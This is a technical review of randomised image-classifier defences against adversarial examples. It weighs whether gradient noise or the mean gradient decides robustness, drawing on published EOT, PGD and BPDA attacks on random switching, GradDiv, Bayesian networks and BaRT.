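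One possible difference is the mean gradient, because the standard deviations in the table are not divided by it. Another is the prediction margin, which is also not held constant. Däubener and Fischer list larger margins as a separate source of robustness in random networks.

The defences also differ in what they randomise. Dropout and Gaussian noise disturb one set of trained weights, whereas switching chooses among parts with different weights. An image that fools one path through the network may not fool another, even if the attacker knows every gradient exactly. The 2019 histograms, in which only switching lacked a clear single peak, may reflect this difference. A standard deviation describes a single peak fairly well, but it can't distinguish one broad hump from several clusters that would move the attack in different directions.

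### A stronger attack and the authors' own checks

The attack behind the table was weak, since it failed on 29% of inputs even against the base network. In the 2019 paper's CIFAR-10 tests, PGD with a limit of 8/255 succeeded 100% of the time against dropout, activation pruning and Gaussian noise, but 51.1% of the time against switching.

This result removes much of the support for the original explanation. The argument was meant to explain dropout's success, but dropout did no better than pruning against this attack, even though its gradients were more widely spread. The two papers used different settings, however, and PGD could make larger changes. Moving all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produced changes of about 1.1 against dropout in 2018. Dropout may therefore have made small adversarial examples harder to find without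 offering any protection at a larger, commonly used limit.

The attack's average success rate of 51.1% against switching is a much better result for the defender, but it also shows that adversarial examples can work across many paths. Averaged over images, an altered image fools about half of the draws. If each example fooled only one of 900 paths, a fresh draw would almost never be wrong.

The 2019 paper also tested two attacks adapted to random networks. The fixed-randomness attack targeted a single frozen path, and EOT used 10 draws per step. Switching remained the strongest random defence in these tests.

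The frozen-path result rules out the simplest shortcut for an attacker, which is to break all the paths by breaking any one of them. It provides little evidence about attacks that target several paths at once.

The EOT result is more informative, and it counts against variance as the full explanation. Averaging 10 draws would reduce the 30 × 30 network's standard deviation from 0.80 to 0.25, about half the single-draw figure for dropout, which PGD broke completely. If the standard deviation alone determined how hard a network is to attack, averaging should have made switching easier to attack than dropout. Switching was harder to attack, so either its mean gradient is much smaller than dropout's, or following the mean gradient is a poor way to fool its paths.

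Ten draws may also have been too few. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that, in a similar test on a different random defence, going from 10 to 20 draws per step lowered robust accuracy by 1.06 points at a limit of 1/255 but by 6.34 points at 8/255, so using 10 draws overstated the defence's robustness at the larger limit. Däubener and Fischer add that different models may need different numbers of draws to reduce the variance sufficiently. Giving every defence the same 10 draws therefore favours the noisiest one.

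The released code raises a further doubt because its default step size is 0.1, while the perturbation limit of 8/255 is about 0.031. If the attack takes ordinary sign steps, every step pushes a pixel value past the edge of its allowed range, and the projection puts it back at that edge. The final value then depends only on the sign of the last gradient estimate, so the 100 steps don't average out the noise. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 and 10 draws per step, the pixel value would end up on average 25% of the way to the correct limit, compared with about 75% when the limit is six steps away. The published experiments may have used other settings, but the default attack needs a shorter step.

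For the 30 × 30 network, an attacker could even compute the exact gradient of the expected loss instead of sampling. They would run each of the thirty first-block channels once, pass each result through all thirty second-block channels, and average the 900 losses. This should take about three times as much computation as the 10-draw estimate, because nearly all the computation is in the convolutional layers, which run only thirty times. Dropout has $2^{256}$ sub-networks, which is too many for this calculation.

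### Independent tests of random switching

Researchers outside the group do not appear to have published an attack on hierarchical random switching. On the project's code page, Wang invited people to test the defence in September 2019 and offered two trained CIFAR-10 networks in March 2021. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of AI systems' ability to break published defences, includes activation pruning among its 46 papers but neither defensive dropout nor hierarchical switching. The benchmark deliberately excludes many variations on the same idea, so the omission may mean little. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) discusses switching as a defence against reprogramming, in which an attacker makes a network perform a task of the attacker's choosing. It criticises the 2019 tests for covering only white-box attacks but does not attack the defence.

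The closest independent test used a simpler kind of switching, in which the defender picks one complete network at random for each prediction. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, studied pairs of networks in which the second was trained on adversarial examples made for the first. With only two networks, the attacker can compute the gradient of the expected loss exactly, so gradient noise does not affect the result.

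One such pair had a robust accuracy of 61.10% on CIFAR-10 under PGD on this exact expected loss, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The first network alone scored 45.66%, so random choice appeared to add about 15 points. Dbouk and Shanbhag then wrote an attack that takes the networks one at a time. For each network, it estimates the shortest route across the decision boundary, adjusts the image in that direction, and keeps the change only if the pair's average accuracy does not rise. Under this attack, the pair's robust accuracy fell to 40.71%, below that of the single network.

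They attribute PGD's failure to the expected loss itself. Suppose the defender picks at random between two linear classifiers whose gradients are at right angles. Each boundary is 0.8 away from the image, and the attacker may move a distance of 1. Moving straight towards one boundary crosses it and fools the defender half the time. The average gradient points halfway between the two, so a move of length 1 in that direction covers only 0.71 towards each boundary and crosses neither. The attack therefore fails even with an exact gradient, although adversarial examples exist within the limit.

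When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest expected loss, the attack became slightly weaker, with robust accuracy rising to 62.95%. If gradient noise or a poor search had been limiting the attack, the extra attempts should have made it stronger.

The gap was larger still for three networks trained so that adversarial examples for one would rarely fool the others. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack had targeted one of the other two. When each network was equally likely to be chosen, robust accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.88% under the new attack.

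Hierarchical switching may behave differently because it has hundreds of paths, which share channels. An attack that visits each path in turn would also need more computation, though an attacker could start with a sample of paths. But Dbouk and Shanbhag's results show that testing with PGD, even with exact gradients, can badly overstate the robustness of a network that switches among trained parts. The 51.1% success rate is therefore best treated as a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve against hierarchical switching at that limit.

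## Is it the spread of the gradients or their average direction that matters?

In their table of nine networks, Wang and colleagues measured the spread of the gradients but not the length of the mean gradient. Only the mean gradient matters to an attacker who can average as many draws as they like.

The attacker chooses a small change $\delta$ to the image $x$ before the defender makes the draw, so $\delta$ comes outside the average:

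$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[L(x+\delta,\theta) - L(x,\theta)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\delta \cdot g(\theta)\right] = \delta \cdot m,$$

where $g(\theta)$ is the input gradient on draw $\theta$ and $m$ is the mean gradient. The variance has dropped out. Under an $L_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the best change points along $m$ and gains $\varepsilon\|m\|_2$. Lee and colleagues conclude that the averaged gradient used in EOT is locally the best direction for raising the expected loss.

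The noise affects only how much computation it takes to find the mean gradient $m$, so a network with noisy gradients and a large mean gradient is slow to attack but still breakable.

Suppose network A has two equally likely gradients, $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, while network B has $(0.2, 1)$ and $(0.2, -1)$. In both networks the first entry never varies and the second has a standard deviation of 1, so their gradient variances are equal. The mean gradient is $(3, 0)$ in A and $(0.2, 0)$ in B. A step of length 0.1 along the mean raises the expected loss by 0.3 in A and by 0.02 in B.

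### Mean resultant length

A mean gradient can be long because the individual gradients are long or because they agree. To isolate agreement, Lee and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1 and take the length of the average:

$$\rho = \left\|\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\frac{g(\theta)}{\|g(\theta)\|_2}\right]\right\|_2.$$

This is the mean resultant length, $\rho$. It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if their directions cancel. It is 0.95 for network A and 0.20 for network B. The square of $\rho$ is the average cosine of the angle between the gradients from two independent draws, so $\rho = 0.5$ corresponds to an average cosine of 0.25.

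If the gradients all have about the same length, $\rho^2$ is close to $R^2/(1+R^2)$, where $R$ is the length of the mean gradient divided by the total standard deviation. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) uses an expression of this form to link gradient consistency to the signal-to-noise ratio. It studies attacks that transfer between image classifiers, and its noise comes from tiny changes to the input rather than from randomness in the network. It proposes that averaging over randomly resized copies of an image reduces the noise in an unstable gradient but disturbs a stable one. If so, an attacker shouldn't add random transformations to an attack on a network whose random draws already give similar gradients.

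Lee and colleagues then bound the attacker's gain. If no gradient is longer than $M$, their theorem limits the first-order gain from an $L_2$ step of length $\alpha$ to $\alpha M \rho$. The proof takes the gradient's length outside the average, which is safe only when length is unrelated to direction. With two equally likely one-dimensional gradients, $+2$ and $-1$, the directions cancel and $\rho$ is 0, so the theorem allows no gain at all. Yet the mean gradient is 0.5. A version that always holds uses the average length $\ell$ and adds a correction for how much the lengths vary:

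$$\|m\|_2 \le \ell\rho + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big|\,\|g(\theta)\|_2 - \ell\,\big|.$$

In the example, $\ell$ is 1.5 and the correction is 0.5, which is exactly the mean.

The usual cross-entropy loss scales each draw's gradient by how close that draw is to a mistake. With two classes, the loss gradient equals the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. A draw that is 99% sure of the correct class therefore has a multiplier of 0.01, while an undecided draw has a multiplier of 0.5. As a result, the mean gradient is weighted towards directions that fool the draws least sure of the correct class, even if the directions alone would cancel exactly.

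### Training a network to scatter its gradients

Lee and colleagues first checked that direction matters on its own. They ran PGD with the true gradient rotated by a chosen angle around a random axis at each step. As the angle grew towards 90°, accuracy recovered and the attack raised the loss by less, roughly in proportion to the cosine of the angle, as the inner product predicts. An attacker can therefore be quite far off the true direction and still do damage, since about half the gain remains at 60°.

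Their defence, GradDiv, adds a training penalty that grows when different random draws give similar gradients for the same image. One version penalises an estimate of concentration computed from $\rho$, and another penalises the average cosine between pairs of gradients. The third rewards gradients that span a large volume, which is greatest when they are at right angles to each other. Three sampled gradients per image were enough for training.

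They applied the penalty mainly to Adv-BNN, a Bayesian neural network trained on adversarial examples. Roland Zimmermann had found in 2019 that Adv-BNN was considerably less robust when the attack used averaged gradients (recounted in *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024). That made it a natural model on which to try making the average gradient less useful.

For the first MNIST test image, GradDiv cut the mean resultant length of 100 sampled gradients from 0.64 to 0.15, and cut the rise in loss under EOT-PGD (PGD with gradients averaged by EOT) by about 75%. The two reductions are strikingly similar, but they come from one image, and the perturbation limit was 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is much too large for a linear approximation to be reliable. The new length is also close to the floor, since 100 mutually perpendicular gradients would have a mean resultant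 length of 0.1.

Scattering the gradients also made adversarial examples transfer less well between draws. Lee and colleagues took 50 draws of each network, attacked each draw with PGD at the same limit of 0.4, and tested the resulting examples on the other draws. Average accuracy rose from 24% without GradDiv to 75% with it.

This protection is much weaker against an attacker who uses more than one draw. At the same limit, EOT-PGD with 20 draws per step reduced the GradDiv network's accuracy to 15.6%. Examples made for one draw rarely fooled another, but an attack that sampled many draws usually found a change that fooled their averaged prediction. Poor transfer between single draws is therefore weak evidence that the draws have few adversarial examples in common.

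The CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern. The limit was 8/255, PGD ran for 50 steps, and each prediction averaged 20 draws:

| Attack | Accuracy of Adv-BNN | Accuracy with GradDiv |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| PGD on one fixed draw | 66.3% | 75.7% |
| PGD with a new draw at each step | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| EOT-PGD with 10 draws per step | 43.4% | 45.9% |

The GradDiv network lost fewer than two points of accuracy against an attack that used one fixed random draw. It beat Adv-BNN by 9.4 points against that attack and by 2.5 points against EOT-PGD, where the reported standard deviations were 0.5 and 1.7 points.

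A further test varied the number of draws at a perturbation limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. GradDiv's advantage over Adv-BNN was 6.8 points with 5 draws per step, 3.7 with 10 and 0.4 with 20. Between 5 and 20 draws, the GradDiv network lost 8.7 points and Adv-BNN only 2.3. If GradDiv had mainly shortened the mean gradient, its advantage should have remained when the attacker averaged more draws. On CIFAR-10, GradDiv seems mostly to have raised the number of draws an attacker needs.

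GradDiv does better on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. At a limit of 0.03, its advantage only fell from 8.8 points with 5 draws to 7.3 with 20. Some of that advantage comes from ordinary accuracy, which rose from 54.9% to 60.3%, but scattering the gradients may also have given some protection that holds up with more draws. Lee and colleagues also tried GradDiv on a different random network, which adds noise between layers. Its advantage there on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 points with both 5 and 20 draws.

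On MNIST the effect depends on the perturbation limit. The networks below had all trained on adversarial examples with a limit of 0.3. The two random networks faced EOT-PGD with 20 draws per step, and the ordinary network faced PGD:

| Perturbation limit | Ordinary adversarially trained network | Adv-BNN | Adv-BNN with GradDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 94.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% |
| 0.36 | 26.6% | 25.8% | 63.3% |
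| 0.40 | 3.5% | 0.02% | 15.6% |

At the limit used in training, GradDiv lowered accuracy by five points, and the network with no randomness did best. Beyond that limit, the accuracy of the other two networks collapsed, while that of the GradDiv network declined more gradually. Perhaps the penalty competes with learning to resist the training attacks but also makes the network depend less on that one limit.

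Another result makes the high MNIST figures doubtful. At a limit of 0.38, using more than 20 draws per step weakened the attack on the GradDiv network. More draws give a more accurate estimate of the mean gradient, which should help if the mean gradient leads to adversarial examples. Either the mean gradient was leading the attack to weak perturbations, as it did for Dbouk and Shanbhag's pairs of networks, or the noise had been helping the search. In both cases, a better attack would probably lower the accuracy further.

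### Cancellation at one image may not last

The first-order bound describes the gradients at a single point, but an attack moves the image away from that point. Suppose that moving an image a distance $t$ in some direction makes the correct class's lead over the other class $1 + 10t$ on half the draws and $1 - 10t$ on the rest. At $t = 0$ the two gradients are equal and opposite, so the mean gradient and the mean resultant length are both zero.

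A PGD attack that starts from a random nearby point might begin at $t = 0.1$. The first kind of draw now classifies the image more confidently, so its loss gradient shrinks to $-1.2$. The image is on the second kind's decision boundary, where the gradient is $+5$. The mean gradient is 1.9, which pushes the image further in the same direction. At $t = 0.2$ the second kind of draw gives the wrong label, so a defender who predicts from a single draw is wrong half the time. The two gradients point in opposite directions throughout, but their lengths differ as soon as the image moves.

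In this example, a defender does much better by averaging the two draws' probabilities. At $t = 0.2$, the probability of the correct class is 0.95 under one draw and 0.27 under the other. The average is 0.61, and it never falls below one half. Opposing gradients can therefore protect an averaged prediction even when single-draw predictions are vulnerable.

*DRIFT* tests scattered gradients on photographs from ImageNet. It puts four small trained filters in front of a fixed classifier and penalises similarity between the gradients that pass through different filters. For one classifier, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy under EOT-PGD was 3.7% without these penalties and 53.8% with them. Accuracy under an attack that ignored the filters was about 76% in both cases, so the penalties made a difference only when the attacker took the defence into account.

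That is a far larger gain than GradDiv's, but the theory offered for it is shaky. Its central lemma makes the chance of transfer proportional to the square of the cosine between two filters' gradients, whereas the attacker's first-order gain depends on the cosine itself. At a cosine of 0.1, the square understates the effect tenfold. Orthogonal gradients also can't remove the attacker's signal when there are only four of them. If the four are equally long, their average is still half as long as each one, and an attacker can compute all four exactly. Halving the attacker's gain seems too small a change to explain a 50-point rise in accuracy. The defence's own developers also ran the tests, and an attack that handles the filters one at a time would be more informative than another that averages over them.

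### The angle to the draw that classifies the image

Däubener and Fischer approach the problem from the defender's side. The attacker computes a change $\delta$ on one set of draws, and the defender classifies the changed image with the average output of another set. For a linear classifier, the changed image reaches the boundary with a wrong class only after travelling a distance of

$$\frac{\text{lead of the correct class}}{\|\text{gradient of that lead}\|_2 \,\cos\alpha},$$

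where $\alpha$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the shortest route to the boundary on the defender's draws. The attack fails exactly when this distance is longer than $\delta$ for every wrong class. An attacker who is 60° off has to travel twice the shortest distance, and one who is 84° off nearly ten times. At 90° or more, the attack never reaches that boundary.

They checked this condition on 100 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The condition predicted accuracy well for small perturbations. A second condition, which drops the assumption of linearity, gave almost no guarantee for larger ones.

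Däubener and Fischer gave the attacker between 1 and 100 draws, and up to 1,000 for some networks. More draws made every network less accurate, as the theory predicts. The cosine rose with the number of draws but, as expected, stayed below 1.

More draws on the defender's side made little difference. These are the accuracies under a single-step attack that averaged 100 draws:

| Network | Defender uses 1 draw | Defender uses 100 draws |
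|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, FashionMNIST | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| Infinite mixture, FashionMNIST | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| Noisy input (variance 0.1), FashionMNIST | 40.6% | 39.7% |
| Dropout at a rate of 0.6, CIFAR-10 | 47.2% | 47.0% |

Averaging removes noise from the defender's gradient, which both narrows the angle and shortens the gradient. The narrower angle hurts the defender and the shorter gradient helps. These effects cancel, because the expected value of the gradient's length times $\cos\alpha$ is the inner product of the attack direction with the mean gradient. This inner product doesn't depend on how many draws the defender takes.

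The calculation is about an average effect. As with a vote, more draws help the defender on images that are misclassified in a minority of draws and usually hurt on images that are misclassified in most of them. In these networks, the gains and losses seem to have roughly balanced.

Däubener and Fischer also compared networks whose mean gradients were almost equally long, which the earlier dropout and switching experiments did not do. The infinite mixture has the same layers as the Bayesian network, but its training objective leaves its weights more variable. Its mean gradient was 3% shorter than the Bayesian network's, and its gradient noise was three times as large. When the attack and the prediction each used 100 draws, accuracy under attack was 48.0% for the infinite mixture and 36.5% for the Bayesian network.

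This is the best evidence so far that variance helps when the mean is held nearly fixed, but the attacker had averaged 100 draws. From the reported averages, the attack direction should have had a cosine of about 0.88 with the mean gradient for the infinite mixture and 0.99 for the Bayesian network. These estimates are rough because both quantities vary from image to image. The attacker therefore lost only about a tenth of the possible first-order gain to the extra noise, which may not explain the whole gap.

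Across the two noisy-input networks, doubling the variance of the input noise from 0.05 to 0.1 raised accuracy under attack from 35.9% to 39.7%, while the mean gradient hardly changed. By the same estimate, 100 draws gave the attacker a cosine above 0.99 in both cases, so gradient noise can't explain the improvement. A likelier cause is that training with more input noise also produces a smoother classifier.

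### Do a Bayesian network's gradients cancel out?

A stronger claim is that the mean input gradient of a Bayesian neural network is zero. The network draws its weights from a posterior, a distribution that favours weights in proportion to how well they explain the training data and how plausible they were beforehand. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the mean input gradient is zero at almost every point of the data, in the limit of infinite data and very wide, fully trained networks.

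The proof treats real images as a thin surface within the much larger space of possible pixel values. In the limit, every sampled network fits the data perfectly, so the loss is constant along the surface and any gradient is perpendicular to it. For any network with such a gradient, the proof constructs another that agrees with it on all the data but has the opposite gradient. If the prior gives the two networks equal weight, so does the posterior, and their gradients cancel.

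The theorem requires the exact posterior and an uninformative prior. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reaches the limit and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close one is. They still expected ordinary networks to keep some protection. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, the expected gradient shrank as they added training points and hidden units.

They then attacked networks trained on MNIST, limiting perturbations to 0.1 and averaging gradients over 250 draws. They trained one network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples closely from the true posterior, and another with variational inference, a faster approximation. Under PGD, the first network's accuracy was 97.0% and the second's was 93.8%.

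In a control from the same experiment, moving every pixel value up or down at random by the full 0.1 reduced the first network's accuracy to 85.0%, so random changes fooled it far more often than PGD did. Carbone and colleagues read this as a sign that vanishing gradients had disabled the attack. The result also shows that adversarial examples existed within the 0.1 limit and that PGD missed them, which is gradient masking.

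Feng and colleagues examined the code and found three faults in the attack. It twice applied the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The repetition flattened the probabilities and weakened the attack. Very large scores caused numerical errors that set many gradients to exactly zero. The code also averaged the gradients of the separate draws, although the defender averages their probabilities to make a prediction.

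The third fault comes down to how the attack weights the draws. If draw $i$ gives the correct class a probability $p_i$ and has a loss gradient $g_i$, the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, g_i.$$

Draws that the attack has already fooled have a small $p_i$ and so get little weight, which concentrates the attack on draws that still give the right answer. An attack that uses a plain average weights every draw equally and wastes effort on those already fooled. In Carbone and colleagues' limit, all the sampled networks agree on the data, so the weights are equal and the theorem covers both gradients, but in a real network the two gradients can differ considerably.

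With the faults corrected, PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to 2.19% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% for variational inference. These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones, because the new attack used a perturbation limit of 0.3 instead of 0.1, which must account for some of the drop.

Other results from Feng and colleagues avoid this problem. On FashionMNIST, with a limit of 0.1, their own network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was 6.7% accurate under PGD. Carbone and colleagues had reported 82.6% at that limit, though for a different architecture. Feng and colleagues also found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for another Bayesian defence. With those faults, accuracy on FashionMNIST at 0.1 appeared to be 40%, but they would expect roughly 6% under a corrected attack.

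They also compared Bayesian networks with ordinary ones under the same attack. On FashionMNIST, an ordinary network scored 8.0%, slightly above the 6.7% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, three approximate Bayesian methods scored between 4.2% and 5.3%, and an ordinary network scored 4.7%. Ten draws per step were enough for these attacks. Any cancellation in networks of this size gave no visible protection.

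Feng and colleagues criticize the experiments, including those in a 2022 follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, but do not dispute the theorem. Carbone and colleagues themselves noted that even a tiny mean gradient can guide a sign-based attack. The network is protected only if the mean is so close to zero that the attacker can't recover its signs with a practical number of draws, and stays that close as the attack changes the image.

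Some newer Bayesian defences do not depend on gradients cancelling out. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) builds sampled attacks into the training objective, so that the posterior favours weights that resist them. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) does something similar for linear models and finds that the modified posterior is consistently more robust than the standard one. In a linear model, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input is the weight vector, so the average gradient over the posterior is the mean weight vector, which is zero only if the average prediction ignores the input.

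## Can an attacker average the noise away?

If a random network's mean gradient points towards adversarial examples, an attacker who averages the gradient over enough random draws should find them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences newly accepted at a major machine-learning conference. They counted random gradients as a form of gradient masking, along with gradients that are missing or wrong and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Seven of the defences relied on one of these effects. The researchers' attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

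### Random resizing and activation pruning

One of the broken defences was random resizing and padding. When Xie and colleagues proposed it, they dismissed an attack that accounts for all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible", arguing that fooling so many patterns at once would take extremely long and might never converge. They instead tested weaker attacks, which targeted the undefended network, one fixed pattern or a fixed set of patterns. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled one undefended network on every image, but with the defence added, that network classified 96.9% of the same altered images correctly. The strongest attack in the original tests reduced the defended network's accuracy to 32.8%.

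Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which takes new draws at every step, so the attack could not overfit to a fixed set of patterns as the earlier one had. It also didn't need to run every pattern, because the number of draws an attacker needs depends on how much the gradients vary, and hardly at all on how many patterns exist. With perturbations limited to 0.031 (about 8/255), the attack produced its chosen wrong label on every image and reduced accuracy to 0%. An attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

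The same paper reported that EOT with ten draws per step reduced the accuracy of activation pruning to 0%, but the attack was run on a weakened copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's re-implementation predicted from a single pass, whereas the original averaged over many. To keep accuracy on unaltered images at about 83%, he had to sample twice as many units per layer as the original. A unit with an average share of its layer's activation then survives about 86% of the time instead of 63%, and the variance of its random multiplier falls from about 0.58 to 0.16.

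Against the correct version, which averaged 100 passes, the attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then made adversarial examples on the same network with pruning switched off, and these succeeded 70% of the time. An attack that ignores a defence shouldn't beat one that takes it into account, so they saw this as a sign of gradient masking.

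Their final attack used pruning when computing the network's output but not when computing the gradient. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces an awkward part of a network with a more convenient one for the gradient calculation only. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The gradient computed without pruning differs from the gradient of the expected loss, so it gave the attack a consistent error but much less noise. The attack still worked because pruning leaves the trained network's behaviour largely intact. This result gives the gradient-variance argument some support, since a long attack failed on the noisier version, but the protection disappeared once the attacker had a steadier gradient.

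### Attacks that take one draw per step

Most of the early EOT attacks computed far more gradients than they needed. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran five published attacks with a single draw per step. Three came from Athalye and colleagues and two from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a later set of attacks on published defences. Gao and colleagues kept the original code and changed only settings such as the number of draws, the number of steps and the step size:

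| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success rate | Gradients computed without EOT | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Detection using random noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

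(The network with discontinuous activations is not random. Its gradients are so erratic that the original attack averaged them over many slightly shifted copies of the image.)

Gao and colleagues attribute their attacks' success to the implicit averaging that comes from taking a new random draw at each step. This explanation fits the attacks on cropping, discontinuous activations and detection, where they used smaller steps. But in the other two attacks, they kept the step size the same and did not increase the number of steps. The attack on random resizing succeeded after 200 steps with one draw each, whereas the original attack had taken 1,000 steps with 30 draws each.

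The supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* reports a step size of 0.1 for the attack on random resizing, more than three times the perturbation limit. As with the default step in the random-switching code, sign steps of that length would make the final image depend only on the last gradient, so the gradient from a single draw must have been accurate enough without averaging. According to the same supplement, the pruning test used the 2018 setting, so its result presumably applies to the weakened version, not the one that withstood 10,000 steps.

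Gao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fixing the attacker's total at 50 gradient computations. They rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Ten steps with five draws each worked as well as fifty steps with one draw each. Both attacks fooled the network on every image when any wrong label would do, and on 99.0% of images when the attacker needed a particular label.

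EOT, which averages gradients over several random draws, helped against stronger noise. Gao and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing, which added Gaussian noise to the input and took a vote over 500 predictions. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, single-draw attacks worked well if they ran for enough steps. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 100 steps of 10 draws had a targeted success rate of 40.3%, while 1,000 single-draw steps, the same total number of draws, had a rate of 34.8%.

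The step sizes may have put the single-draw attack at a disadvantage. To average the noise as well as a ten-draw attack, it should take steps about a tenth as long, but the shortest step Gao and colleagues tried (0.5/255) was an eighth of the longest (4/255). They report in their supplement that single-draw attacks did better with short steps and EOT attacks with long ones. Against the discontinuous activations, a single-draw attack with short steps and an EOT attack with long steps made almost the same progress for the same number of gradients.

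These results weaken the gradient-variance argument as an explanation of why the early defences seemed robust. If a few hundred noisy gradients are enough to break a defence, the noise can't have been large compared with the mean gradient. The defences seemed robust mainly because they were first tested with single-step attacks, fixed random draws or attacks computed on the undefended network.

### Where more draws did not help

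Sitawarin and colleagues found that plain averaging failed against a defence built on BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which applies a random selection of image transformations, such as blurring, cropping and colour changes, in random order. They tuned the strength and frequency of the transformations to make the defence as robust as possible. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defence selected 14 of 18 transformation types for each draw and averaged the probabilities from 20 draws.

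They compared three attacks: PGD with EOT, an attack of their own, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, here combined with EOT. The perturbation limit was 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04% | 81.12% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.79% | 33.83% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.46% | 61.13% |
| Their attack | 6.34% | 29.91% |

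Their attack replaced EOT's usual loss, which averages the cross-entropy losses of separate draws and so gives the most influence to draws the attack has already fooled. The new loss first averages each class's score over the draws, then subtracts the correct class's average from the highest average among the wrong classes. This weights every draw equally, so draws the attack has not yet fooled still influence its direction.

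A second change halved the part of the gradient that came through the layers bypassed by the network's skip connections, which carry a signal past a group of layers unchanged. Other researchers had developed this technique to make adversarial examples transfer between networks. The attack also replaced plain PGD steps with aggregated momentum, which combines several running averages of past gradients, some reaching further back than others. Aggregated momentum alone, with the original loss, reduced accuracy on Imagenette to 23%, though slowly. The new loss and the skip-connection change, without momentum, reduced it to 51%.

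Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower gradient variance. They took the sign of each single-draw gradient, measured how much each entry's sign varied across draws, and averaged the result over all entries. Attacks with lower variance were generally stronger. The original EOT loss had the highest variance and the worst results, and the score-difference loss had the lowest variance of the losses they compared.

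But the changes altered more than the variance. A direct test is to keep the loss and take more draws, which reduces the noise in the averaged gradient and nothing else. After 200 steps on Imagenette, the accuracies were:

| Loss | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of separate cross-entropy losses (EOT) | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
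| Difference of averaged scores | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
| The same, with the skip-connection change | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

Using four times as many draws did not help the usual EOT attack, so noise in its gradient estimate probably wasn't what limited it. Increasing the number of steps from 200 to 800 also helped little, lowering accuracy by less than two points. With the score-difference loss, more draws and more steps both clearly helped. If the loss is badly chosen, an attacker can average away the noise in its gradient and still follow a poor direction.

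A further change supports this reading. Each draw normally has its own selection and order of transformations. When all the draws in a step used the same selection and order, accuracy under the usual EOT loss fell from 70.79% to 51.44%, although the measured variance fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. Since a sign is either +1 or −1, these variances mean that a draw typically had the more common sign about 59% of the time before the change and 62% after. Doubling the draws would reduce the noise in the average by about as much, but it had not strengthened the attack with this loss.

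Sharing an arrangement makes the average a worse estimate of the full expected gradient, because each step covers only one arrangement. The attack may still have done better for the same reason as Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, which fooled one network at a time. Gradients from draws that share an arrangement may point in similar directions, so their average fools that arrangement, while an average across different arrangements may not fool any of them.

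On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered accuracy by only four points more than EOT. Sitawarin and colleagues offer no direct explanation and treat the remaining 29.91% accuracy as substantial robustness. Plain EOT had already removed 47 of the original 81 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 18 of 89 on Imagenette, so less accuracy remained for a better loss to remove. The two defences also differed in their tuned transformations, network and perturbation limit, and some transformations work poorly on images as small as CIFAR-10's. The step-by-step comparisons of losses and optimisers used Imagenette, so an attack developed on CIFAR-10 might lower accuracy further.

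### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The original tests of BaRT had a separate fault. Some of its transformations, such as reducing the number of colours, have no useful gradient, so the tests used gradients from small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. This is also BPDA, but with a much poorer substitute than the unpruned network. Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the network could not learn to imitate a crop that moves pixels much further.

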